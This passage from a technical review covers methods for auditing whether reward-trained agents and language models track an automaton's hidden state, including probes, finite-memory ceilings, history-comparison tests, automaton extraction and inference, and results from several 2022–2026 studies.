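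Like the last-digit task, "ends with 101" can be played well without knowing the state. The agent sees how many steps remain, so it can write 1 with three steps left, 0 with two left and 1 with one left, whenever it has control, without remembering any earlier symbols. Each of these symbols is right with probability 0.75, so the success rate is 0.75³, or about 0.42, which is the best achievable. The same method works for "ends with 1000", so on either task an edit that failed to change an agent's choices would not show a fault.

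This also suggests a simpler explanation for why probes can read the state. In both tasks, the state depends only on the last few symbols. A recurrent network might retain those symbols without having learned anything about the goal, and a probe could then read the state from them. Probing the same network before training would test this, but Allchin reports that comparison only for language models. Without it, the high probe gaps on these two tasks are weak evidence that the agents learned the state from reward.

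The problem does not arise in the same way for permutation automata, where each symbol only rearranges the states. Suppose all the states are possible at some step. Across those states, the chances of success after writing one symbol are the same numbers as after writing any other, in a different order, so their totals are equal. If one symbol were at least as good as the others in every state, all the symbols would be equally good in every state. So whenever the choice matters, the right symbol depends on the state, and an agent that knows only the time can't play perfectly.

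Eight of the 21 random automata with planning gaps are permutation automata, and the other 13 merge states. Perfect play on the eight requires some information about the state, so it makes sense to ask why the agents fail to turn a readable state into good choices. On the 13 that merge states, the experimenter should first use the oracle to check whether the best symbol ever depends on the state. If it doesn't, the agent's poor play can't be a failure to use the state.

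## What can be learned from outputs alone

An outside auditor often can't see an agent's activations, and so can't probe or edit them. An auditor who knows the task's automaton can still learn a good deal about what the agent remembers from its choices. The auditor can calculate the best that an agent with limited memory could play, or compare the agent's choices after different histories that lead to the same state.

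### Finite-memory ceilings

A finite-memory ceiling is the highest return a policy can achieve using only the last m symbols. Allchin computes it exactly from the automaton. An agent whose return stays above this ceiling must be using information from further back in the string.

Allchin gives win rates for a divisibility-by-7 task in which strings are 8 symbols long and the agent controls each step with probability 0.8. The best possible play wins 79% of the time, and random play wins 14%.

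| Policy | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0.18 |
| Sees the last symbol | 0.71 |
| Sees the last two symbols | 0.76 |
| Sees the last four symbols | 0.96 |
| Knows the state | 1.00 |

An agent can earn most of the available return here without tracking the remainder. Always writing 0, which requires no memory, wins 44% of the time, or 0.56 of the optimum, mainly because a string of eight 0s is divisible by 7. Starting with 0 and then repeating the last symbol works better. If a random 1 appears, this policy keeps writing 1s, and because 111 is 7 in binary, a number with a run of three or six 1s among 0s is also divisible by 7. The policy wins 57% of the time, or 0.71 of the optimum, which is the ceiling for policies that remember only one symbol. A return four times that of random play therefore doesn't show that an agent tracks the remainder.

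Ceilings also depend on the length of the string. In parity, a policy that sees one symbol plays perfectly on strings of length 2, because the only earlier symbol is in view. On longer strings, the environment will eventually draw m + 1 random symbols in a row. The oldest is then out of view and has made the count equally likely to be even or odd, so the visible symbols give no information about which it is. As strings get longer, the ceiling for any fixed m falls towards that of random play, 0.67 of the optimum. In the last-digit task, which requires no memory, every ceiling equals the optimum, so no return can show that the agent remembers anything.

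A single measured return above a ceiling may be noise. Over 1,000 episodes, near-optimal play on the divisibility-by-7 task has a standard error of about 0.016 in normalised return. The four-symbol ceiling is only 0.04 below the optimum, or two and a half standard errors. Picking the best of many training checkpoints makes a lucky result more likely. Allchin, who used this ladder to score language-model agents, therefore requires sustained return above a ceiling.

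Even a secure result rules out only policies limited to the last m symbols. An agent that scores above the four-symbol ceiling might use the last six of the eight symbols, or it might have a different kind of memory. The parity player described earlier, which counts only the 1s since its last choice, exceeds every ceiling on long strings without keeping the full count.

A return below a ceiling doesn't show that the agent has a short memory, since an agent that tracks the state perfectly may still choose bad actions. Allchin checked the calculation of the ceiling against a full enumeration of policies only for m = 1.

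### Histories that lead to the same state

An agent's average return summarizes whole episodes, so it does not show which histories the agent confuses. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's outputs after particular histories. The networks it studies are generative models, which give a probability for each possible next symbol, and an automaton defines which sequences are valid.

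The compression test uses two histories that reach the same state. Both have the same valid continuations, so the model should permit the same continuations after each. The distinction test uses two histories that reach different states. By Nerode equivalence, some continuation is valid after one history but not the other, and the model should permit that continuation only where it is valid.

A more common test checks only whether the model's next prediction is valid, and a poor model can pass it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

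The rule "no three 0s in a row" shows how the new tests work. Its state is the number of 0s at the end of the string so far, plus one more state for strings that have already broken the rule. A 1 is always valid, and a 0 is valid unless the string ends in 00. Suppose a model is too strict and rejects a 0 whenever two of the last three symbols were 0s. Everything it permits is valid, so it passes the common test.

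The model fails the compression test. The histories 1 and 001 reach the same state, since both end in a 1, but the model permits a 0 after 1 and not after 001.

The model's result on the distinction test is mixed. The histories 1 and 10 reach different states, although either symbol can follow both. The shortest continuation that separates them is 00, which is valid after 1 but not after 10. The model also permits 00 only after 1, so its distinction recall, the share of real differences that it reproduces, is 1 for this pair. But it also permits 010 after 1 and rejects it after 10, although the rule allows it after both. This lowers its distinction precision, the share of the model's differences that are real.

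An auditor can make similar comparisons for an agent trained by reward. In the parity task with one step left, the correct symbol is 0 after 00 or 11, and 1 after 01 or 10. An agent that always writes 0 treats equivalent histories alike but never distinguishes even from odd. An agent that copies the last symbol treats 00 and 11 differently, although they reach the same state. Both agents choose correctly after half of these histories, so they would earn the same return if all four were equally likely. The auditor should use the oracle to exclude positions where either symbol is optimal, because differences there don't reduce the return.

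These comparisons don't limit the observer's memory. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) develops a version that treats histories as equivalent when agents with bounded memory can't tell them apart.

### Street maps and board games

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They used a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and turned each route into an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

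| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models did very well on legal turns and on the probe. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But it usually failed the compression tests, because it permitted different continuations after histories that led to the same state. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but still failed half of the compression tests. Its compression precision was 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, so the problem appeared only over longer continuations.

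The compression test is strict. It samples 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and the pair fails if there is a single discrepancy. A turn counts as permitted if the model gives it a probability above 0.01, so a turn with probability 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other would be a discrepancy, though the difference hardly matters in practice.

Two further experiments don't depend on that threshold in the same way. In one, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the model's map.

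The other experiment forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. The shortest-route model's poor scores on both tests therefore accompanied a serious practical weakness, but the random-walk model's compression failures did much less harm.

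In Othello, the tests separated two models that had similar scores on the older measures. The model trained on random games had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00. This agrees with the activation edits described earlier, which showed that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of each model's moves, only 5% of this model's games remained valid, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

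Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision on equivalent sets of clues was only 0.21.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the probability threshold and replace it with a search for counterexamples. They trained 24 transformers on chess games. An adversary then played against each model, choosing legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. A model is sound if it always chooses a legal move, so a single illegal reply proves that it is not sound.

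None of the 24 models was sound. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against a model trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, but it failed more often when Balogh and Jelasity began games with random legal moves, which led to unfamiliar positions. The adversary succeeded in 67% of games after 20 such moves and in 86% after 60.

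A failed search would not prove a model sound, because the adversary might be too weak. In one of Vafa and colleagues' detour experiments, an adversary that always played the move to which the model gave the lowest probability did about as well as one that moved at random.

### Testing a network by retraining it

In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network learns from a little extra training. They assign 0 or 1 to each state at random, train the network to predict these labels from a small set of histories, and examine its predictions for other histories. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network groups histories by state, it should predict the same label for histories that reach the same state, and should sometimes predict different labels for histories that reach different states.

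They call this an inductive bias probe, though it uses only outputs. They applied it to networks trained on the movements of a walker along a line with five positions. Every network's top prediction was always a legal step. An LSTM scored 0.78 and a transformer 0.48 on how consistently they gave the same prediction for histories that lead to the same state. On how well they separated histories that lead to different states, the LSTM scored 0.92 and the transformer 0.68.

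On Othello, earlier training on games did not improve the transformer's scores. It scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for separation, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained network. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. This grouping suits a network trained to predict the next move, but it is coarser than the true state, because two boards with the same legal next moves may have different legal moves later in the game.

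In another experiment, a transformer predicted the positions of planets in simulated orbits almost perfectly. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

Retraining changes the agent, which is a drawback in an audit. The results show which groupings the network learns readily, but the original agent may not use them when choosing actions.

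### Correct answers without step-by-step tracking

A network that gives the right answer after nearly every ordinary history may still not update a running state. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study how transformers can simulate an automaton with far fewer layers than the string has symbols. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

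One shortcut works for every automaton. Each symbol defines a rule that turns any current state into the next one, and two successive rules can be combined into one. A network can combine the rules for neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only three rounds for 8 symbols and seven for 100.

Parity has an even shorter solution, in which a single layer can count the 1s in the whole string at once and then check whether the count is even. Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough for a large class of automata, whatever the length of the string. The exceptions include automata whose symbols generate every rearrangement of five objects, for which no fixed number of layers is enough unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

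Shortcuts of this kind are correct in principle, and training can find good approximations. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols labeled with the true state at every step. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs produced a model that was right more than 99% of the time on new strings of the same kind, though training was unstable.

The weaknesses appeared on unusual strings. On parity, accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s. A network that finds parity by counting the 1s has to learn which counts are even, and random strings provide few examples of extreme counts. Only about one in 25,000 random 100-bit strings contains 30 or fewer 1s. Accuracy also fell on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM stayed perfectly accurate in both cases, as did a transformer trained to write out intermediate states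 and give more weight to recent symbols.

The transformers also struggled when Liu and colleagues revealed the true state at only a few steps, while the LSTM again did well. This matters for agents trained by reward because their feedback is even sparser. An auditor can look for such shortcuts in an agent by changing the length of the strings or the mix of random symbols, then comparing the agent's return with the oracle's new optimum.

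Later work suggests that the problem with length persists. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) used rearrangements of five objects and found signs that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each string length. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of task, each of its transformers made at least one error in tracking the state on every string of 100 or more symbols. Its LSTM tracked the state without error on 99.9% of strings of length 40 but only 85.8% of strings of length 1,000, so a recurrent design does not guarantee reliable tracking either. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason for caution about its baselines.

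Writing out intermediate steps helps with some automata more than others. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), transformers that wrote out their steps handled much longer strings when the task was a simple cyclic counter, but generalised poorly when it involved arbitrary rearrangements. Researchers can't yet predict which solution a network will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) poses the open question of when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or pairwise methods.

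### Extracting an automaton from the agent

An experimenter who can inspect the network's internals can also turn the agent into an automaton and compare it with the task's automaton. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) extracts an automaton by inserting elements into a trained recurrent policy that restrict its memory and observations to a limited set of discrete values. Each memory value becomes a state of the automaton, and changes between values become its transitions.

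To compare the two automata, the experimenter can run both from their start states on the same symbols and record every pair of states that can occur together. If the extracted automaton has six states and the task has three, there are at most 18 pairs to check. If each extracted state always occurs with the same task state, the agent's memory determines the task state on strings of every length, which no sample of outputs could establish. If an extracted state occurs with both "even" and "odd", the agent has merged them, and the oracle can show whether this hurts its performance.

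This conclusion applies to the original agent only if the extracted automaton behaves the same way. The experimenter therefore has to compare the agent's and the automaton's choices, including on long strings, where small differences in memory can build up.

An agent can play well without agreeing with the task's automaton, because it may not need every state. Agreement also doesn't guarantee good play, since the agent may use the right states to pursue the wrong goal.

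Researchers often minimise an extracted automaton by merging states that always lead to the same actions. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) warn in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that this can merge states that differ in meaning. Suppose an agent always writes 0 in the last-digit task but still stores the last digit. Its extracted automaton has two states before minimisation and one afterwards. Comparing the two versions shows that the agent remembers the digit but doesn't use it to choose what to write. Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full version and simplify it in ways that preserve the policy's main decision points. They report new insights from case studies on seven Atari games and three control tasks.

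### Information that an agent has but does not use

If an agent's choices reliably vary with the hidden automaton's state, its network must contain information about that state, even if a linear probe can't read it. But we can't tell from its outputs alone whether an agent whose choices never vary with the state lacks that information or just doesn't use it.

Simple measures of return are a poor substitute for a probe. Across Allchin's tasks, the shortfall from the optimum and the drop in return on longer strings had rank correlations of only −0.29 and −0.25 with the probe gap. Comparing the agent's choices after particular histories would show more, such as which states it confuses, but would not reveal a state that has no effect on those choices.

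A probe has the opposite weakness, because it can read a state that the network does not use. Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes to read the board from their chess models and had an adversary choose moves that would mislead the probe. When this attack led one of the models trained on the largest datasets to make an illegal move, the move was illegal on the probe's board at least 80% of the time. The activations usually contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model still made it.

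## What happens with language-model agents

Allchin also tried the audit on pretrained language models, since most software agents that carry out long tasks for users now run on them. He calls this trial a feasibility check and leaves it out of the preprint's main claims. The trial used Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from 2024, in sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models are small and several generations old, so the trial does not measure what frontier systems can do. It is more useful for showing how the audit has to change when a network already holds a lot of information before the experimenter trains it.

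### The task as tool messages

In this version, a software tool sends the model each step of the string as a short message. Allchin left the rule out of the prompt, and replaced the symbols with arbitrary tokens so that the model could not recognise a binary counter from its training text. When the agent has control, it answers with a single token, which becomes the next symbol. The automaton is the same as before, so the oracle needs no change. The probe reads the activations just before the model chooses.

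The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. If it could write "remainder so far: 3" after each symbol, it could play perfectly by looking up the last value in its own text and updating it, without tracking the remainder internally. A probe of the activations before the model wrote might miss the state, and a probe afterwards might detect only the words the model had just written. Neither result would show whether the network can track the state without the text. Forbidding written reasoning avoids this problem, but it makes the agent less like those in everyday use, which often reason in text before they act.

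### What the models held before training

Allchin first probed the unmodified models. On divisibility by 5 with strings of 8 symbols, the probe read the remainder from the 3B model with a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracies on each state, so guessing scores 0.20 when there are five states. On parity, the probe scored 0.75, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With strings of 24 symbols, the probe for divisibility by 5 scored only 0.09 above chance on the 3B model and 0.14 on the 7B model.

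The untrained model probably wasn't counting in fives, because it had seen neither the rule nor any reward and so had no way to learn that this remainder mattered. More likely, it kept a record of the recent symbols from which the probe could work out the remainder. This is easier with short strings. An 8-symbol string allows only 255 possible histories before a choice, compared with more than 16 million for a 24-symbol string, so many of the same histories will occur in both the episodes used to fit the probe and those used to test it.

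### Fine-tuning on the true state

Allchin then fine-tuned the models to name the true state, as a counterpart to the capacity check on small networks. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the range of recovery across the four model sizes, from one training run for each size, task and length.

| Task | 8 symbols | 16 symbols | 24 symbols |
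|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.66–0.90 | 0.30–0.54 | 0.23–0.64 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Divisible by 5 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.21–0.34 | 0.17–0.19 |
| Divisible by 7 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.13–0.17 |

Recovery fell as strings got longer, and larger models did little better. At 24 symbols, the 1.5B and 14B models were within 0.04 of each other on all three divisibility tasks. Allchin left parity out of the size comparison because training on its longer strings was unstable.

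These figures are lower bounds on what the models could represent, since a different training run might have achieved more. The fine-tuning seems to have been rather ineffective. On divisibility by 5 at length 8, the untrained 3B model's accuracy of 0.61 corresponds to a recovery of about 0.51, and fine-tuning on the right answers raised recovery only to 0.53.

A much smaller model did better, which also suggests that the transformer design was not the obstacle. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-160M to track rearrangements of five objects. This model is about a tenth the size of the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the trial. They used 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements and supplied the correct arrangement at every step. The trained models were essentially perfect on new sequences up to about the training length, but failed abruptly on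 longer ones.

Checking divisibility by 5 is a special case of tracking rearrangements of five objects. Appending a 0 to a binary number turns the remainders 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, and appending a 1 turns them into 1, 3, 0, 2, 4. Both are rearrangements of the five remainders, so a network that can track all rearrangements of five objects can also track the remainder. Allchin's low recoveries at 24 symbols are therefore probably due more to the training or the wordier format than to a limit of transformers.

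Unlike the small networks, Qwen2.5 mostly failed the capacity check at 24 symbols, so a probe that finds nothing in an agent trained by reward can't show whether the agent learned its task or only its reward.

### Where a transformer keeps the state

Li and colleagues also worked out how their models tracked the arrangement, which affects where an auditor should look for it. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. These tests, together with probes, ruled out step-by-step tracking and fitted the pairing shortcut described earlier, in which each layer combines the results for neighbouring stretches of the string. Such a model has the state of a short string in an early layer but that of a long string only in a deeper one. An auditor who probed only one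 early layer would therefore wrongly conclude that the model loses track as strings get longer. Allchin reduced this risk by using separate validation episodes to choose the layer.

Other models in the same experiments first computed whether the total rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce, and then worked out the rest. On sequences long enough that they began to get the full arrangement wrong, they still got this odd-or-even property right. Recovery does not show this kind of partial success. With three objects there are six arrangements, and a network that tracked only the odd-or-even property, without error, would have a recovery of just 0.2.

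The order of the training data alone could determine which of two methods a model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between them, and model size made little difference. An audit of one trained copy may therefore not apply to another.

### Six runs that peaked and fell back

The 3B model didn't learn divisibility by 5 with 8 symbols when Allchin trained it by reward. A simple policy-gradient algorithm made its play worse. PPO, which also did better than simpler algorithms on small networks, was more stable but didn't improve the model's play over 300 iterations. Two of the three PPO runs ended at 0.53 of the optimum, about where they had started, and the third ended at 0.27, below random play at 0.36. The probe read the state about as well after training as before. PPO did work on an easier task, in which the agent only has to reach a permanent success state.

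The more informative experiment used the 8-symbol divisibility-by-7 task from the discussion of finite-memory ceilings. An agent that remembers only one symbol can reach at most 0.71 of the optimum on this task, and one that remembers four can reach at most 0.96. Allchin trained the 3B model on the task six times with PPO.

All six runs spent time on a plateau between 0.47 and 0.68. Five then climbed to peaks between 0.95 and 1.05 (values above 1 are sampling noise). Four of these later collapsed to about 0.13, below the 0.18 of random play, and the other fell back to the plateau.

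A calculation from the exact automaton, which is not Allchin's, suggests a simple explanation for the low levels. Always writing 0 earns 0.56 of the optimum, near the middle of the plateau. Always writing 1 earns only 0.06, because eight 1s make 255, which leaves a remainder of 3. When Allchin re-evaluated two collapsed checkpoints (saved copies of the agent), both scored 0.06. The agents may therefore have got stuck writing only 0 on the plateau and only 1 after the collapse. A count of the symbols they wrote would show whether they did, but Allchin doesn't report one.

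Allchin saved checkpoints in three of the runs and probed some of those checkpoints. The table gives the re-evaluated return and the balanced accuracy of a linear probe applied just before the agent chooses. Chance accuracy is between 0.14 and 0.20.

| Run | Iteration | Phase | Return | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| A | 135 | plateau | 0.66 | 0.38 |
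| A | 225 | collapsed | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| B | 105 | plateau | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| B | 240 | plateau | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| B | 285 | peak | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 300 | collapsed | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| C | 135 | plateau | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 195 | peak | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| C | 210 | peak | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| C | 225 | peak | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| C | 300 | plateau | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The probe could still read the state from both collapsed checkpoints, even though they played worse than chance. Allchin interprets this as a policy that fails while its representation survives, which would be a planning gap. But if the agents wrote almost only 1s and the probe used their own episodes, the remainder would mostly cycle through 1, 3 and 0, so the probe could infer much of it from the position in the string. If all seven remainders occurred, position alone could give a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.43, so it couldn't fully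 explain the 0.78 reading, but it could have contributed.

The individual readings also look noisy. In run C, the probe's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.46 within 15 iterations, although the agent still played well. In run A's collapsed checkpoint, a linear probe scored 0.80 at the last symbol of the string, while a neural probe scored only 0.21 there. A neural probe can represent nearly everything a linear one can, so its low score suggests that it had too little data or that its training failed.

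### Comparing with the untrained model instead of chance

Allchin could compare the probe's readings with chance because the small network started from random weights. That comparison would be misleading on Qwen2.5, where the probe already read 0.87 on the untrained model. Only one of the 11 trained checkpoints in the table exceeded that. A reading of 0.70 on the plateau, though far above chance, therefore does not show that reward taught the agent the state. To credit training with a readable state, an auditor has to show that the reading rose above the untrained model's on the same kind of strings.

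*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses another demanding baseline, the information a model needs to predict the next symbol. The study gives off-the-shelf language models long sequences from random processes with known hidden states. The symbols don't determine the hidden state, so the best summary is a set of probabilities, one for each state, called a belief state. Linear probes could read these probabilities from the models' activations. The study then checks whether the activations contain more about the belief state than next-symbol prediction requires. In one process, the belief state is linearly equivalent to the information needed for that prediction, and the probe correctly found no surplus.

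The high starting point also helps explain why Allchin reports no language model that earned a high return without the state. Such a model would have had to pass the capacity check and earn a return clearly above random play while a probe for the state stayed at chance. On short strings, the models could learn from reward, but the probe could read the state before training and could still read it at least partly afterward. On long strings, the probe began near chance, but the models did not pass the capacity check and no algorithm raised the return.

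This negative result depends on requiring the probe to be at chance. Allchin used looser cut-offs for small networks, requiring only a recovery below 0.5 and a return of at least 0.85. Run B at iteration 285 and run C at iteration 210 would meet both, with returns of 0.87 and 0.86 and recoveries of about 0.4. These are noisy readings from single checkpoints, whereas Allchin judged small networks on averages over five trained copies. Even so, they are closer to the pattern Allchin was looking for than the summary suggests. Both returns are below 0.96, the ceiling for an agent that remembers four symbols, so neither agent needed the full remainder.

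### How much written reasoning changes

Tests of a newer model of the same family show how much the ban on written reasoning matters. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B for the arrangement of five items after a series of rearrangements. Without visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 cases after two rearrangements, and it typically gave the latest rearrangement as its answer. With written reasoning, it was right in 96 of 100. It made no errors in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, using about 240 tokens for each, but got every step right in only 6 of 8 cases with 128 rearrangements and 1 of 4 with 256.

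*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for older models. Among the models tested, the smaller and older ones did much worse once they had to apply two updates, and written reasoning generally helped. Both studies prompted existing models and did not train them by reward on the task, so they show how written reasoning affects state tracking, but not whether reward would teach a model to write down the right state.

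Lee's main experiment also shows how a probe can supply an ability that the model lacks. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, was right in only 2 of 299 cases after two rearrangements. Lee trained a reader to identify each rearrangement separately from the model's frozen activations, then used a lookup table to combine them. The reader made no errors on 299 test sequences of 43,687 rearrangements each, though on a second machine the system failed on one of 299 new sequences. The model's activations contained information about each rearrangement, but only the lookup table tracked their combined effect. A probe powerful enough to combine the rearrangements itself could make the same model appear to hold the state. The preprint comes from a company that is promoting this method and has withheld its training recipe, but this point about probes doesn't depend on the method's commercial merits.

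An experimenter could audit an agent that reasons in writing by treating the text as part of its memory. They could ask the agent to write down the state at each step and compare it with the automaton's state. They could then alter a written state, the textual equivalent of an activation edit, to see whether the next action changes as the table predicts. The audit would still be incomplete, because the agent might also use information it had not written down.

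*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares evidence from a model's activations with evidence from its answers in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. It trains linear probes to predict the hidden facts from the activations just before the model acts, and separately asks the model to infer the same facts from the same context. An auditor could use this comparison to look for a state that probes can predict from a model's activations but that is missing from its answers.

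### Hidden variables that last across tasks

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents on series of tasks that share a hidden variable. The variable stays the same throughout a series, whereas an automaton's hidden state changes with every symbol. In one example, an agent plays ten games of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000. The answer is always one of the same three numbers, but the agent isn't told this. An agent that notices the repetition can try those numbers first instead of starting every game with the same search.

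Without a hint, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often started each game in such a series afresh. Some noticed the pattern but didn't use it. After nine games in a wider range, Gemini wrote that all the answers had been between 1,461 and 2,278, then opened the tenth game with 5,365. This resembles a planning gap, except that the evidence is in the model's words instead of its activations. Telling a model the hidden variable lowered its score in some games, so doing this isn't a simple test of whether missing information was the problem.

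Mittal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using an algorithm that compares each attempt with others in a group. They trained one version on single games and the other on whole series of ten games. The table gives total reward over a series.

| Game | Untrained | Trained on single games | Trained on series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 |
| Word Ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 |

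In Word Ladder, where the player changes one word into another through intermediate words, the agent trained on single games earned nearly as much reward as the one trained on series. A high reward in this game is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses the hidden variable. In number guessing, the difference was large. The agent trained on series improved by 75% from the first game to the last, while the one trained on single games got slightly worse.

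To find out where the advantage came from, Mittal and colleagues had one agent play the early games, then gave its full history to another agent to play the later ones. An early player that gathers better evidence should raise the score of whichever agent takes over, while a later player that uses evidence better should score more from the same history. In number guessing, replacing the early player with the agent trained on series raised reward in the later games by 0.7% to 17.4%, and replacing the later player raised it by 13% to 30%, so the advantage came mainly from better use of the evidence. The test needs no access to activations, but it can't show whether an agent that plays badly failed to infer the hidden variable or inferred it and ignored it.

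### Frontier models and exact states

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) comes closest to an audit of frontier models. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model receives a long list of operations on variables and must give the final values, which a program can compute exactly. At the easiest of the four difficulty levels, variables keep their first value. At the next, new values overwrite old ones. The two hardest levels include additions to a variable's current value and swaps between variables.

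Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well on the two easier levels. On the harder levels, their performance fell to chance as inputs grew to 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. This division resembles Allchin's warning sign, because overwriting a variable merges different histories, while adding to it or swapping it keeps them distinct. The match is inexact because the harder levels also include some overwriting.

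Some of the failures may have little to do with tracking. Lee ran part of the benchmark with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Opus 5.5 answered 17 of 30 long addition problems correctly, and all 13 failures reached the limit. GPT-6 Sol answered only 1 of 30 correctly, although it reached the limit just twice. Quadrupling the limit and increasing the reasoning effort raised its score only to 4. When the models could write and run a program, they solved 24 to 30 of the 30 problems in each set. An auditor would therefore have to specify the output limit and the available tools, because both can change the result more than the choice of model does.

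The way a task is presented also affects performance. Petty and colleagues found that small pretrained models scored near the maximum on the easiest level in one text format, but near chance when the same sequences appeared as spreadsheet cells. Allchin's trial used only one style of tool message, so another style might have produced different recoveries.

None of these studies is a full audit of a frontier model. The StateBench tests have exact states, but they examine only the models' answers and do not use reward to train them on the task. Allchin's trial combines exact states, reward training and activation probes, but its largest model trained by reward had 7 billion parameters. Repeating it on a closed frontier model would require the developer's cooperation.

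## Automata recovered from checksums and process records

The audits described so far start from a table that the experimenter wrote. Most real software has no such table, so an auditor would have to infer the automaton from examples of accepted and rejected sequences. Allchin did this for two checksum rules and seven public records of business and medical processes. An inferred table can be exactly right, but the auditor can rarely confirm this, and every measurement in the audit depends on the table.

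### Inferring an automaton from labelled strings

Allchin used the regular positive and negative inference (RPNI) algorithm, which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. RPNI is passive, meaning it learns from existing data and can't query new strings. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the general approach, which is to build an automaton that fits only the sample, then generalise by merging states as long as no merge contradicts a label.

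In a sample of five strings from the parity task, the empty string, 0, 11 and 101 are accepted, and 1 is rejected. The algorithm first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the strings in the sample: the empty string, 0, 1, 10, 11 and 101. State 10 has no label because 10 isn't in the sample. The algorithm then goes through the states from the shortest string to the longest and tries to merge each one with a state it has already kept.

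| Merge tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 with the start | Kept. Both are accepting, so a 0 now leads from the start back to itself. |
| 1 with the start | Discarded, because one is rejecting and the other accepting. State 1 stays separate. |
| 10 with the start | Discarded. A further 1 leads from 10 to 101 and from the start to 1, so 101 and 1 would have to merge too, and their labels conflict. |
| 10 with 1 | Kept. This also merges 101 with 11, and both are accepting. |
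| 11 with the start | Kept. Both are accepting. |

The two remaining states form the parity automaton. The third row shows how a label further down the tree can rule out merging two states that look compatible.

RPNI is fast because it keeps the first merge that works and never reconsiders it. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample is much harder. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* that even deciding whether an automaton with a given number of states fits the data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

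### One wrong merge

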